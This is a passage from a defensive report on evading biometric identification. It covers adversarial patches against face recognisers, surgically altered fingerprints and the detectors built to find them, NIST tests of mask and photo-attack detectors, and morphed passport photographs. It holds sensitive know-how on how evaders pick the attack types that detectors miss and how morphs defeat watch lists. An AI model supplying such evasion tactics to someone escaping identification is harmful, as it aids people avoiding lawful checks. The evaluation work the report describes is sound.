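Another kind of defence finds the suspicious area and covers it before recognition. In *RADAP*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained one network to mark the outline of a patch, using patches with many irregular shapes. They separately trained the recogniser on faces partly covered by similar shapes, because they considered the usual rectangles too uniform. They report better protection than earlier defences and higher accuracy on unaltered faces than an undefended model. This is plausible, since covering part of a face in training leaves the rest visible.

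However, an attacker who obtains the patch-finding network can design a pattern that it overlooks. To make this harder, Liu and colleagues add a step that alters the marked area. They note that rectangle training does not have this weakness because it uses no separate patch-finding network.

Certified defences against patches do not need to locate the pattern correctly. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes PatchGuard++, which uses a network whose internal features each depend on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a limited number of them. The system hides each possible group of affected features in turn and compares the resulting predictions to detect a patch. *CertMask* (2025) continues the work on certified masking.

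Liu and colleagues write that two leading defences of this type work well against small patches but poorly against larger ones. They add that many patch defences target image classification, whereas real face recognition is often open-set.

Masking could still help a police search. The system might cover each part of the probe in turn and report a match if any of the covered versions exceeded the threshold. At least one version would hide a small worn pattern completely. But every version would give strangers another chance to match. With 36 positions for the cover, a search that normally returns one stranger could return up to 36. That may be acceptable for a second search in an important case, but it would create a lot of extra work in routine use.

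### When the object attracts attention

A common objection to these attacks is that people will notice an odd object. Sharif and colleagues make this point about heavy make-up, which might defeat a bank's surveillance system but could also attract the attention of bystanders and the police. They intended their frames to look ordinary, but left testing whether anybody would notice them to future work. The wearer who needed larger frames shows that evading the model can conflict with avoiding attention. This is less of a problem with masks, because they became common during the COVID-19 pandemic and a coloured one may not look suspicious.

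Staff can notice a suspicious worn pattern only if they look at the person or the image. At a staffed border gate, an officer can ask a traveller to take off his glasses. An automated watch-list camera alerts staff to matches, so nobody may look at a person it fails to match. In a search of recorded footage, an examiner sees the probe image, and strange glasses frames are a good reason to distrust an empty candidate list. The examiner can cover the glasses in the image and search again with a recogniser trained on covered faces, while officers look for the same glasses in footage from other cameras.

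Anti-spoofing software can do part of this task when no officer is present. *Face De-Identification* (2026) reports that such software limits the use of flat accessories, which also work less well against commercial systems. But in physical tests it describes, other worn objects got past four commercial anti-spoofing services and two access control systems. An unstaffed gate therefore still needs its own tests with worn objects.

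## Altered fingerprints and the detectors built to find them

A person with altered fingertips still has them at later arrests and border checks, but can take off patterned glasses after passing a camera. People alter their fingertips to evade identification, whereas they wear fake ones mostly to impersonate somebody else. An agency that encounters an altered print has to notice the alteration and then find the person's record despite it. Researchers have worked far more on detecting alterations than on finding the matching records.

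### Documented cases

Many of the recent cases involve borders. Two women got past Japan's fingerprint checks in 2009, according to News18's *Hyderabad*. One was a South Korean whom Japan had deported, and the other was a Chinese woman with surgically altered prints. Yoon, Feng and Jain report in *Altered Fingerprints* (2012) that police arrested the Chinese woman for faking a marriage licence and became suspicious when they saw scars on her hands. The paper also cites reports that hundreds of asylum seekers had damaged their fingertips to avoid a match in EURODAC, the European Union's fingerprint database for asylum applicants. In 2022, police in Telangana, India, arrested two men who they said had performed at least 11 operations to change fingerprints, and two of the men's customers, whom Kuwait had deported, according to NDTV's *Rs 25,000 "Fingerprint Surgeries" Helped Several Get Kuwait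 Visas* (2022).

In a 2014 study, FBI examiners identified 412 records with signs of deliberate alteration in the bureau's national database. Drug offences were the most common reason for arrest, followed by immigration offences, according to an FBI article that Crime Scene Investigator Network reposted in 2015. Many of the people were trying to return to the United States after deportation. Yoon and colleagues put the size of the database at 71 million records, so the examiners found about six altered records per million. The true number is probably higher, because the fingerprint system itself detected almost none of the known cases.

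Yoon and colleagues sort altered prints into three types by how they look. In obliteration, the most common type in their data, the ridges are unreadable over part of the fingertip. In distortion, the ridges are clear but run in a pattern that does not occur in nature. In imitation, the altered print looks natural, sometimes even to an examiner.

### How far match scores fell

A law enforcement agency gave Yoon and colleagues 4,433 altered prints from 270 people. The prints came from 535 ten-finger cards, of which 57% showed alterations on every finger. Police had arrested 87 of the people more than once, and some of their cards dated from before the alteration. These earlier cards provided 1,335 pairs of prints showing the same finger before and after it was altered.

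Yoon and colleagues used VeriFinger, a commercial matcher, to compare the before-and-after pairs. They set the threshold at a score of 41, which gave no false matches on a reference set of 2,000 fingers, and 83% of the pairs scored below it. The pairs' scores were distributed much like those of prints from different people, but with a larger share of high scores. The matcher could still link a finger to its old record when the damage was small or enough minutiae survived outside the damaged area.

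Imitated prints can fail to match without looking suspicious. Two of them scored only 19 and 28 when compared with earlier records of the same fingers, although NFIQ, the standard quality-checking software of the time, gave both prints its best grade.

Yoon and colleagues tested only one product, a matcher that is now at least 14 years old, so the 83% is a poor guide to the exact rate for a current system. It is plausible that other commercial products would fail in a similar way, as they expected, because all of them rely on the ridge pattern that the alteration changes.

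### A detector based on ridge flow

The detector that Yoon and colleagues built relies on the fact that ridges change direction gradually over most of a natural fingertip. It works as follows:

1. The software crops the print to a standard size and turns it upright.
2. It estimates the direction of the ridges in each block of 8 by 8 pixels. Together, these directions form the ridge-flow field.
3. It fits a smooth mathematical surface to the whole field.
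4. In each block, it measures the angle between the observed direction and the smooth model. The result is an error map.
5. It counts the minutiae around each point to make a density map, because scars and damaged areas produce many false minutiae.
6. It divides each map into nine cells and records how often low, medium and high values occur in each. With 21 levels per cell, this gives 189 numbers per map.
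7. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, turns the combined numbers into a score for how natural the print is. A score below a set threshold raises an alarm.

Step 3 has to allow for the fact that a ridge has no front or back, so 0° and 180° are the same direction. The software therefore doubles each angle θ and fits one polynomial to cos 2θ and another to sin 2θ. The polynomials are of degree 6 in the horizontal and vertical position. They can follow the broad curves of a natural print but not an abrupt turn at a scar. If the model gives the direction θ̂, the error in a block is

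ε = min(|θ − θ̂|, 180° − |θ − θ̂|) / 90°

If the ridges in a block run at 170° and the model gives 10°, the angle between the two directions is 20°, not 160°, because ridges have no front or back. The error is then 0.22. If the ridges beside a scar run at 80° and the model gives 10°, the error is 0.78.

Natural prints also have a few points where the ridges turn sharply, such as the centre of a loop, so a large error alone does not prove alteration. The classifier uses the number of large errors and the cells they fall in.

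### Detection rates and image quality

Many fingerprint systems already reject poor images, so Yoon and colleagues compared their detector with NFIQ, a measure of fingerprint image quality. They treated the lowest of NFIQ's five grades as a flag and set their detector to the same false alarm rate.

| Test | False alarms | Altered, found by NFIQ | Altered, found by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
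| Single prints (4,433 altered, 27,000 natural) | 2.1% | 31.6% | 70.2% |
| Ten-finger cards (453 altered, 2,700 natural) | 0.3% | 26.5% | 66.4% |
| Single altered prints from a second agency (254) | 2.1% | 9.4% | 33.1% |

NFIQ estimates whether an image is clear enough to compare, not whether its ridge pattern is natural. A distorted print can still be clear, and about 7% of the altered prints received the best grade. NFIQ detected mainly obliterated prints, while the detector found obliterated and distorted prints about equally well. Both had trouble detecting imitation. An agency should therefore ask for the detection rate for each type of alteration, since a high average may result from a test set with many obliterated prints.

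The card test flags a person only when at least six of their ten prints look altered. Yoon and colleagues chose this rule because five unaltered prints are generally enough to identify someone. The rule also avoids flagging people who have only one or two scarred fingers.

Some of the prints counted as false alarms may have been altered. The natural prints came from a public collection, and three of the clear ones that the detector flagged looked altered when the researchers examined them.

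The results from the second agency are much worse. Its images varied more in resolution, compression and the way officers had taken the prints, and the detector had not trained on any of them. In the main test, Yoon and colleagues repeatedly trained on nine tenths of the prints and tested on the rest. They do not mention keeping all of a person's prints in the same group, so the detector may have trained on other fingers of the people in the test. The 33.1% is therefore the better estimate of what an agency would get if it used the detector without retraining it on its own images.

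### The European comparison

European researchers later tested detectors of this kind in INGRESS, an EU-funded project. They began with a small collection because the law restricts access to police images and researchers cannot ask volunteers to alter their fingers. Ellingsgaard, Sousedik and Busch (2014) used 116 altered and 180 unaltered prints in *Detecting Fingerprint Alterations by Orientation Field and Minutiae Orientation Analysis*. They rebuilt the ridge-flow method and combined it with a count of points where the ridge direction is abnormal.

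The combination detected 94.6% of the altered prints, with a reported error rate of 2.4%. Ellingsgaard and colleagues define this error rate as the share of altered prints that the detector missed, but that share would be 5.4%, so the 2.4% is more likely the false alarm rate.

The project then obtained prints from real cases, and Haraksim, Anthonioz and colleagues (2016) compared six detectors on two sets of them in *Altered Fingerprint Detection*. Police and border agencies supplied the first set, which contained 795 altered prints, many of them altered deliberately, and 140 earlier prints of the same fingers. The second set contained 819 prints from an operational collection held by the University of Lausanne, and most of the damage to these prints was probably accidental.

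The combination from the 2014 test was the best of the six, but its equal error rate was 13.9% on the police set and 21.5% on the Lausanne set. The worst of the six had rates of 24.8% and 29.8%. The prints in the 2014 test may have been easier, because many came from dermatological collections and an atlas of unusual patterns, which tend to contain striking examples.

Haraksim and colleagues also tested an earlier version of the detector by Yoon and colleagues, which they received as a finished program and could not adjust. It detected 32.3% of the altered police prints, almost the same share as the 2012 detector found in the second agency's prints, and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the unaltered ones. The false alarm rate is imprecise because it represents only four of 140 prints, but the similar detection rates are good evidence that the 70.2% from the main 2012 test would not carry over to a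 new agency.

Haraksim and colleagues concluded that border posts could not use the detectors for early warning, because catching at least 70% of altered prints would cause an unmanageable number of false alarms. The best detector found 76% of the altered police prints and flagged 14.3% of the unaltered ones. At that rate, a border post that checked one finger of each of 10,000 honest travellers a day would stop about 1,430 of them. In *Improving Fingerprint Alteration Detection* (2015), Gottschlich, Mikaelyan and colleagues also emphasise low false alarm rates, because each alarm takes up an expert's time. They compared eight features at a false alarm rate of 1%, but they used the small 2014 collection, and each test included only 100 unaltered prints, so 1% was a single print.

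Haraksim and colleagues saw more use for the detectors inside a fingerprint database. An agency could run every incoming print through a detector and send the suspicious ones to a slower matcher designed for damaged prints. False alarms would then only use computing time, so the agency could accept many more of them.

### The 2018 neural detector

Tabassi, Chugh and colleagues (2018), in *Altered Fingerprints*, let a deep network learn the signs of alteration from images. They trained it on 4,815 altered prints from 270 people and as many valid ones, using four fifths of the images for training and the remaining fifth for testing, in five rotations. The network detected 99.24% of the altered prints at a false alarm rate of 2%. (The conclusion of the paper gives the rate as 1%, but the results section and the abstract give 2%.)

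Some of this large apparent improvement on the 70.2% from 2012 is surely real, since a network can detect signs that nobody thought to measure. But Tabassi and colleagues drew their test prints from the same collections as their training prints, so the result gives little evidence of how well the detector would work on another agency's images. The 2012 detector lost more than half its detection rate when it was applied to a second agency's images.

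The way Tabassi and colleagues divided the images may also have made the test easier. They kept the training and test images separate but do not mention separating the people. The altered prints average 18 per person, and one person supplied 137. If the division was random, the network had trained on other prints of almost everyone in the test, sometimes including another impression of the same altered finger, and may partly have recognised particular scars.

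The altered and unaltered prints also came from separate data sets. A network can learn to tell the sets apart by differences in scanning or compression, which would raise its score without helping it detect alterations. A test on both altered and unaltered prints from an agency that had supplied no training data would address all of these doubts.

Speed also matters for a large database. A smaller network took 6 milliseconds per print instead of 50 but detected only about 92% of altered prints. Tabassi and colleagues also trained a network to mark the altered regions of a print, and it had an equal error rate of 8.5% on small patches of the image.

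### Synthetic altered prints

Real altered prints are scarce, so several researchers have made artificial ones. Papi, Ferrara and colleagues released free software that adds alterations to images of ordinary prints (*On the Generation of Synthetic Fingerprint Alterations*, 2016). Tabassi and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They used it to generate 4,060 prints, which they planned to release to other researchers. They trained their detector only on real altered prints, so its 99.24% result is not evidence that synthetic training data works.

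The generated prints were of lower quality than the real ones. On a newer version of the quality software, which scores images from 0 to 100, they averaged 11, compared with 27 for real altered prints and 46 for valid ones. They were also smaller, at 256 by 256 pixels instead of 750 by 800. A detector trained on them could learn to detect poor quality, which would not help it find a clear but unnatural print.

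Synthetic prints are also unlikely to prepare a detector for alterations nobody has seen before. A network trained on known alterations produces variations on those, and software like that of Papi and colleagues produces the kinds its developers programmed. Their software made the altered images in SOCOFing, a widely used public data set of 6,000 real prints and about 49,000 altered versions. *Single architecture and multiple task deep neural network for altered fingerprint analysis* (Giudice, Litrico and Battiato, 2020) describes the alterations as obliteration and two forms of distortion. SOCOFing has no imitated prints, although imitation was the hardest type to detect in the 2012 tests.

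On SOCOFing, Giudice and colleagues' network missed 1.8% of the altered prints and flagged 0.6% of the real ones. These error rates are more informative than the reported accuracy of 98.21%, because about 97% of the images in the table of results are altered, and a program that called every print altered would be almost as accurate. Even the error rates may be too favourable, because the table probably includes images used in training. It covers 44,790 altered images, although Giudice and colleagues set aside only 30% of the roughly 49,000 for testing.

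A laboratory can measure how well a detector identifies unfamiliar alterations by leaving one type out of training and testing on that type alone. Detectors of fake fingerprints did very badly in such tests, as an earlier section described. Synthetic prints are more obviously useful for testing matchers, because each one comes with its unaltered original. A laboratory has such a pair from a real case only if the police took the person's prints before the alteration.

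### Finding the record despite the damage

After a detector flags a print as altered, the agency still has to search with whatever the alteration left intact. In one type of distortion, the ridges survive but are in the wrong places. In 1995, officials in Florida arrested a man with a false passport in the name of Alexander Guzman. Examiners reconstructed his original prints by hand and, after a two-week search, linked him to the record of Jose Izquierdo, a fugitive drug offender.

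Reconstruction is impossible where the ridges are gone. For severely obliterated prints, Yoon and colleagues suggest treating the image like a fingermark from a crime scene. An examiner marks the readable minutiae, and the system searches with those alone. A network that marks the altered regions, like the one Tabassi and colleagues built, could speed this up. The FBI article recommends recording as much of the finger as possible, including the skin below the first joint, so that examiners have more to work with. These searches will still miss matches more often than searches with whole prints.

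A person's other fingers are often the best way to identify them. About 15% of the cards in the 2012 data had five or fewer altered prints, and a normal search with the remaining prints would probably find those people. Even when all ten are altered, some may still match. If each finger independently had an 83% chance of falling below the threshold, all ten would do so for only 16% of people (0.83¹⁰). However, the damage to one person's fingers is likely to be similar, so the true share is probably between 16% and 83%. Accepting a match on any single finger would also give strangers ten chances to match, and large systems usually combine the scores of all ten fingers instead.

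The Chinese woman who entered Japan had prints exchanged between her hands. A search normally compares a left thumb only with other left thumbs, so it would have missed prints that were otherwise intact. Yoon and colleagues propose ignoring finger positions in such cases. This is reasonable for a suspicious case but too slow for every traveller, because comparing every finger with every other takes 100 comparisons per record instead of 10. At a million comparisons a second, the speed they give for systems of the time, a search of 5 million records would take more than eight minutes instead of 50 seconds.

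Matchers for altered prints would make these searches easier, but the evidence for them is weak. In *Innovative Deep Learning Architecture for Enhanced Altered Fingerprint Recognition*, Abdullah, Hamad and colleagues (2025) used a standard image network to turn prints into embeddings. They report accuracies of 96.7%, 98.8% and 99.5% on easy, medium and hard alterations from SOCOFing. They call the alterations real, but Giudice and colleagues explain that software produced them. Their data set had only 301 images from four people, including the unaltered prints, and a fifth of it was set aside for testing. Those are far too few images to predict performance in a police database.

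Accuracy also varied oddly, rising with the severity of the alteration and falling to between 8% and 30% when Abdullah and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold from 0.92 to 0.72. Lowering the threshold cannot reduce the number of correct matches, so the drop must come from the system wrongly matching prints of different fingers. The high accuracy figures may therefore consist mostly of correct rejections. If each altered print is compared with all 40 fingers of four people, a system that never declares a match is right 97.5% of the time. An agency would need to know the false non-match rate on altered prints at a false match rate low enough for its own database.

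Yoon and colleagues also recommend searching with a second trait, such as the face or iris. They caution that surgery can affect those too, but altering only the fingers does not help a person evade a face search.

### What an alarm says about a person

A deliberate alteration is itself a useful lead. In the FBI study, nearly all the people with deliberately altered prints had long criminal records. But the examiners drew their cases from a criminal database and picked those that looked deliberate, so the finding does not apply to everyone a detector flags.

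The detectors find damage, whatever its cause. Haraksim and colleagues explicitly left intent out of their study. Tabassi and colleagues say that age and occupations such as bricklaying can make valid prints look altered. Skin diseases and the side effects of a cancer drug can also remove ridges. The rule of six altered fingers protects a cook with one burnt thumb but not a bricklayer whose work has worn down all ten fingerprints. If officers treat every alarm as a sign of guilt, the harm will fall mostly on manual workers and sick people.

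Looking at the hand resolves many of these cases. The FBI article recommends that officers inspect the fingers and contact the bureau whenever a print looks unusual or the system returns it as an error. An examiner can then compare the scars with the person's explanation and take further prints. Until then, the agency should record an empty search result as inconclusive, because the person may have no record or the damage may have hidden it. This applies whether the damage was deliberate or came from manual work such as bricklaying.

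## Masks, make-up and morphed photographs in government tests

Researchers who tested detectors of altered fingerprints had to work with the few real cases that agencies would share. Government agencies have run larger tests of software that detects masks and manipulated photographs, and the developers never see the test images.

### Who entered NIST's 2023 test

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) covers 82 detectors that 45 developers sent to NIST in January and February 2023. All 82 looked for impersonation, but only 27 also looked for evasion. These numbers support Europol's judgement that the field concentrates on impostors.

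Each detector received a finished colour photograph or video and scored how likely it was to show an attack. The detector could not use extra sensors or ask the person to blink or turn their head. A watch-list camera has the same restriction, because the people who pass it do not cooperate. But the test photographs were much better than most security footage, since each showed one cooperative person with a neutral expression near the centre of the image.

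NIST used about 21,000 genuine photographs and about 20,000 attacks of nine types. It had planned to keep all nine types secret so developers would not tune their detectors to particular attacks. Afterwards it named the three that several developers detected well: flexible silicone masks that cover the whole head, protective face masks such as surgical masks, and photographs held up to the camera on paper or a tablet.

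The named types are therefore the easier ones. Make-up may or may not be among the other six, so the test gives no public figure for it. Make-up used as an attack is probably hard to detect, because many people wear it for ordinary reasons and a detector that reacted to any make-up would flag them all.

### Results for evasion

Ngan and colleagues scored evasion as a separate task. They included the impersonation attacks, reasoning that a person who successfully looks like someone else no longer looks like themselves. They also added four attack types that appeared only in this task.

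The table shows the share of attacks missed (APCER) when each detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of genuine photographs. The "best" column gives the lowest rate among the 27 detectors for each attack type. "Kakao" is the second detector from the Korean company Kakao Brain, and it came first on more types than any other detector. For the last column, NIST added the scores of four detectors, including Kakao's. The pooled figures in the bottom row are calculated from the image counts and the rates.

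| Attack type | Images | Best | Kakao | Four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unnamed) | 3,310 | 13% | 13% | 6.2% |
| 2 (unnamed) | 105 | 12% | 12% | 1% |
| 3, silicone mask | 207 | 5% | 57% | 1% |
| 4 (unnamed) | 619 | 62% | 82% | 26% |
| 5 (unnamed) | 256 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6, protective face mask | 1,209 | 0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 7 (unnamed) | 4,629 | 14% | 14% | 1.7% |
| 8, photograph on paper or tablet | 1,417 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
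| 8, close-up | 1,417 | 6% | 12% | 15% |
| 9 (unnamed) | 6,473 | 5.2% | 10.7% | 0.3% |
| All images pooled | 19,642 | | 13% | 3.5% |

The figures for the smaller sets are imprecise. NIST gives a margin of 3 percentage points either way for the best result on silicone masks, and the real uncertainty is larger if many of the 207 photographs show the same mask.

A detector's good result on impersonation is a poor guide to how well it detects evasion. NIST used the same photographs of silicone masks and of type 4 in both tasks. CyberLink's second detector missed 1% of the silicone masks and 13% of type 4 in the impersonation task, but 60% and 63% in the evasion task. Ngan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that developers design their impersonation and evasion functions for different attacks. An agency could run both functions on every probe, but this could nearly double the false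 alarms.

Some detectors also seem to rely on clues outside the face. When NIST zoomed in on the held-up photographs until the hands and the edges of the paper or tablet were out of view, the share that Kakao's detector missed rose from 1.8% to 12%. Ngan and colleagues write that errors rose for all detectors, but their results show that misses fell from 47% to 30% for a detector from Face Direct.

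Video helped some detectors but not others. On 209 attacks that NIST had as both stills and videos, switching from still to video cut Kakao's miss rate from 11% to 4% but raised that of Aware's second detector from 68% to 81%.

### The type an evader would choose

As with altered fingerprints, the average miss rate depends on how many images of each type the tester collected. Type 4 made up 619 of the 19,642 attack images. A detector that missed all of them and caught every other attack would have an average APCER of 3.2%. A buyer would think that rate excellent, but any evader who used type 4 would get past the detector.

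Suppose an evader uses attack type i with probability qᵢ, and the detector misses a share aᵢ of attacks of that type. The evader's chance of getting past the detector is

q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + … + qₙaₙ

The pooled average gives an evader's chance of going undetected only if evaders choose each type as often as it occurs in the test set. For Kakao's detector, that average is 13%. If evaders chose the ten rows of the table equally often, their chance would be 20%. An evader who knows the detector's weakness would pick the type with the highest miss rate and have an 82% chance.

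Two detectors with very different average miss rates can also perform about equally against an informed evader. Aware's second detector missed 48% of all the attack images, far more than Kakao's, but their highest miss rates for any one attack type were similar, at 80% for Aware (type 7) and 82% for Kakao (type 4).

Combining four detectors greatly reduced the highest miss rate, to 26%, but that is still more than seven times the combined average of 3.5%. NIST chose the four partly because they did well on these same photographs, so the combination might do somewhat worse on new ones.

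An agency can also lower the threshold until the detector catches 99% of type 4. Kakao's detector would then flag 82% of genuine photographs. Aware's first detector, the best at this setting, would flag 19%, or about 1,900 of 10,000 honest travellers a day.

The highest miss rate applies only to an evader who knows which type works. NIST withheld the descriptions of the poorly detected types, so an evader would probably need a copy of the product to find out.

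### From a missed attack to a missed person

To evade a search, a person has to get past both the detector and the recogniser. ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines a measure for the complete system, the concealer attack presentation non-identification rate (CAPNIR). CAPNIR is the share of attacks with one kind of instrument in which a search does not return the concealer's own record. For a watch list or police database, it is the counterpart of the impostor accept rate that most evaluations report.

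An object that often gets past the detector may rarely stop the recogniser from matching its wearer. Suppose a detector misses 82% of attacks with one object, but the recogniser still matches 90% of its wearers. If the two errors are independent, 8% of wearers get past both (0.82 × 0.10). With another object, the detector misses 14% of attacks, but the recogniser fails to match 95% of the wearers, so 13% get past both. The second object is more dangerous, although its APCER is much lower. NIST tested only the detectors, so its results cannot show which of the nine types is most dangerous to a complete system.

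A search that raises an alarm but returns no record still counts as a non-identification under a literal reading of the CAPNIR definition. Testers should therefore report alarms alongside the CAPNIR, because an officer who can stop the person may still identify them.

The standard also defines a measure of how often an attack produces no response. NIST counted such failures as detected attacks. That is reasonable at a staffed counter, where a clerk would take another photograph. But at an unattended watch-list camera, an image that the software cannot process produces no match, which is what the evader wants.

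Failures on genuine photographs can distort the rankings too. In the impersonation task, Aware's first detector failed to process 3.5% of them. NIST counted these failures as false alarms, so no threshold could bring the false alarm rate to 1%, and the detector received a miss rate of 100% on type 1. When NIST instead limited misses to 1% and compared false alarms, the detector ranked sixth of 82 on that type.

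### Homeland Security's tests of remote identity checks

The US Department of Homeland Security tests systems that let people prove their identity from home by photographing a document and their own face. These tests involve people using phones, which NIST could not reproduce with stored images, but they focus on impersonation. Biometric Update's *DHS S&T reveals liveness detection track details for remote ID validation assessment* says the first series tested whether systems could tell legitimate users from impersonation attempts. According to *IDLive Face*, a page by the vendor ID R&D, the series included 21 systems, 600 tests with genuine users and 1,200 attacks. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that one vendor said its detector had caught every attack, but that false alarm rates in general needed improvement.

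A second series produced results in March 2026. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* described attack detection as "far worse than matching", with large differences between products. The best of 18 detectors missed no attacks, its developer claims in Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. That detector was active, meaning the user has to do something during the check, so it would not work with a watch-list camera.

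These results are only indirect evidence about evasion, given how differently CyberLink's detector performed in NIST's two tasks. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), who include a Homeland Security researcher, found that commercial detectors did significantly worse in low light and when the software took the photograph automatically. That finding is probably easier to apply elsewhere. Security cameras often work in poor light and record people who aren't posing.

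### How a morphed passport hides a wanted person

Masks and make-up change the face in front of the camera, while a morph changes the photograph on the document by blending two people's faces into one image that resembles both.

Suppose a wanted man has an accomplice who is not on any watch list. The accomplice applies for a passport with a morphed photograph that blends both their faces. The clerk sees a fair likeness and issues a genuine passport in the accomplice's name. The wanted man travels on it. The gate matches his face to the morph, and a check of the accomplice's name against the watch list finds nothing.

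Recognisers accept morphs because a morph's embedding can lie close to those of both people in it. If the accomplice's embedding is (1, 0) and the wanted man's is (0, 1), their similarity is 0, as it would be for strangers. A morph halfway between them would have the embedding (0.71, 0.71) and a similarity of 0.71 to each man. This is well above the ArcFace threshold of 0.36, so the passport photo would match both men.

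*FATE MORPH*, NIST's continuing test of morph detection, also measures the share of morphs that match both people in them when the false match rate is one in 10,000. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, results that Mei Ngan of NIST presented in May 2026 showed that leading recognisers had become much more accurate on ordinary photographs over seven years but hardly, if at all, less vulnerable to morphs. This is to be expected, because a good recogniser finds a person's features despite age and bad lighting, and a morph contains features of both people. NIST hopes that recognisers able to tell twins apart will also reject morphs.

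People have used morphs outside tests. A NIST presentation cites a Slovenian police officer's count of more than 40 cases since 2020. It also mentions a German activist who obtained a passport in 2018 with a morph containing the face of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. Several of the Slovenian cases were discovered on one flight in 2020, when a Polish border guard caught a passenger after the group had passed through automatic gates. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* reports that the holders were seeking refugee status in Canada and had paid €15,000 to €30,000.

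The wanted man's face is unaltered when he reaches the gate, so the morph does not protect him if the border agency also searches its watch list with the gate's photograph and the list holds a usable photograph of him.

### Detection with one photograph or two

A single-photograph detector looks for traces that morphing software leaves, such as odd texture around the eyes and nostrils. A passport office can run it on any application. A two-photograph detector compares the suspect image with a photograph known to be genuine, usually one taken live at the border. It mostly uses face recognition to check whether the two faces are similar enough to belong to the same person.

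NIST has tested both kinds since 2018, on morphs that range from crude ones made on websites to images with hardly any visible traces. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reported the early results, and a NIST announcement of August 2025 gave newer ones for the best detectors. The table shows the share of morphs missed at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Detector | 2020 | Best cases, 2025 |
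|---|---|---|
| One photograph, familiar morphing software | 5% (one detector) | As low as 0% |
| One photograph, unfamiliar software | Generally over 88% | Can be well over 60% |
| Two photographs | Very high | 10% to 28% |

The 5% result came from a University of Bologna detector, tested on morphs made with a tool that the university had also developed. On the other sets, it did about as badly as its competitors. Printing and scanning the morphs raised its miss rate by 49%, which probably means percentage points. Most of the other detectors flagged nearly every scanned photograph, including the genuine ones. That is a serious problem for countries where applicants send in printed photographs.

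The single-photograph detectors have improved a lot since then, but mainly at catching morphs made with programs they were trained on. They learn the traces those programs leave, and a new program leaves different ones. Two-photograph detectors do not depend on these traces, so their results vary much less between programs. In May 2026, Ngan gave the example of a leading two-photograph detector that caught about 72% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%. That is the lower end of the 2025 range, so it shows no sign of recent progress, although it is the result of only one detector.

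A second photograph is not always available for comparison, because a first-time applicant who uploads an image may have none on file. At renewal the office has old photographs, but comparing the new photograph with the previous one may reveal nothing wrong if both are morphs of the same two people.

### NIST's advice on using morph detectors

Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, advise agencies to choose a threshold that suits their risk and their staff. If a passport office receives 10,000 applications a day and its reviewers can examine 30 suspicious photographs, it needs a false alarm rate of 0.3% or less. The summary table on NIST's *FATE MORPH* page uses this rate. The threshold also has to suit the photographs. In the 2020 test, some detectors with a threshold chosen for high-resolution images raised more false alarms on low-resolution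 ones.

Morph detection is harder to use at automatic gates, because the recogniser already rejects some honest travellers. If it rejects 2% of them and a morph detector flags 1% of the rest, the gate sends almost 3% to an officer. Ngan and Grother suggest that an agency might make the recogniser less strict to compensate, and acknowledge that more impostors would then get through. A less strict recogniser would also match more morphs, which would undo part of the detector's benefit. Ngan and Grother also suggest skipping morph detection for passports from countries that photograph applicants in person. This adds little risk if those countries do so for every passport.

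When a detector flags a passport at the border, Ngan and Grother recommend the following steps:

1. An officer takes the traveller aside, looks for visible traces of morphing, and compares scars, moles and ears with the passport photograph.
2. The officer takes a new photograph of high quality.
3. Software compares the passport photograph with both the gate photograph and the new one, and those two with each other.

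The two photographs from the same day should be the most similar pair. The passport photograph should match the new one somewhat less well because it is older, and it should match the gate photograph least well because that photograph is also of poorer quality. If photographs of one person usually score about 0.7 with the agency's software, and a two-year-old passport photograph scores 0.45 against the new one, ageing is an unlikely explanation and a morph becomes more plausible. The same score would be much weaker evidence of a morph if the passport were nearly ten years old. Injury or plastic surgery can also lower the score.

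Passport offices can use the search systems they already have to look for morphs. When an honest applicant renews a passport, a search of past applications should return that person's earlier photographs with very high scores. A morph returns them with lower scores, and may also return photographs of the other person in the morph. An honest first-time applicant's photograph should return nobody with a high score, so a fairly high score for a stranger is suspicious. This works only if at least one of the two people in the morph is in the database.

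Checking fingerprints is simpler if the passport contains them. Officials took the accomplice's prints in person, so the wanted man's fingers will not match, however good the morph is.

These measures are second best to preventing people from submitting morphs. Like Europol, Ngan and Grother prefer that an official take the photograph. Where that is impractical, they suggest certified photographers or photo booths that send the image directly to the agency. An unstaffed booth also needs a detector for presentation attacks, because somebody could hold up a tablet showing a morph.

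### Attacks that do not respond to the detector

The Bologna result is a good argument for independent tests. If the university had tested its detector only on morphs from its own tool, it would have reported a miss rate of 5%, and a passport office might have believed it. NIST's tests on secret images, made with many different tools, showed that this figure was too low. NIST also keeps adding new morphing methods, recently two based on diffusion models, whereas the attacks in the 2025 face recognition challenge were fixed and are now public.

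A continuing test can also gradually become less informative. Developers may submit new versions and learn from each set of results whether a change helped, even though they never see the images. Some of the improvement over the years may therefore come from developers adjusting their algorithms to NIST's collection.

The larger limitation, as in the 2025 challenge, is that NIST does not adapt its attacks to any detector. In the 2023 test, it used only attacks with published descriptions so that developers could prepare for each of them. The morph results indicate how much that preparation matters, because unfamiliar software alone can reduce detection from as much as 100% to well below 40%, even though nobody designed those morphs to defeat the detector.

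An agency can use NIST's results for each attack type to rule out weak products, then commission an adaptive test of the one it wants to buy. The testers should try their most successful attack on the complete system, with volunteers whose records are in the gallery, to measure how often the search fails to find those records.

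## Disguised voices and recognisers retrained on altered speech

The attacks in NIST's tests are not adapted to the detector. Speech researchers have tested recognisers that are adapted to a particular alteration. They run a large collection of recordings through a program that alters voices and retrain a recogniser on the results. This form of adversarial training shows how much a recogniser improves when its developers know the evader's method.

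### Voices compared with faces

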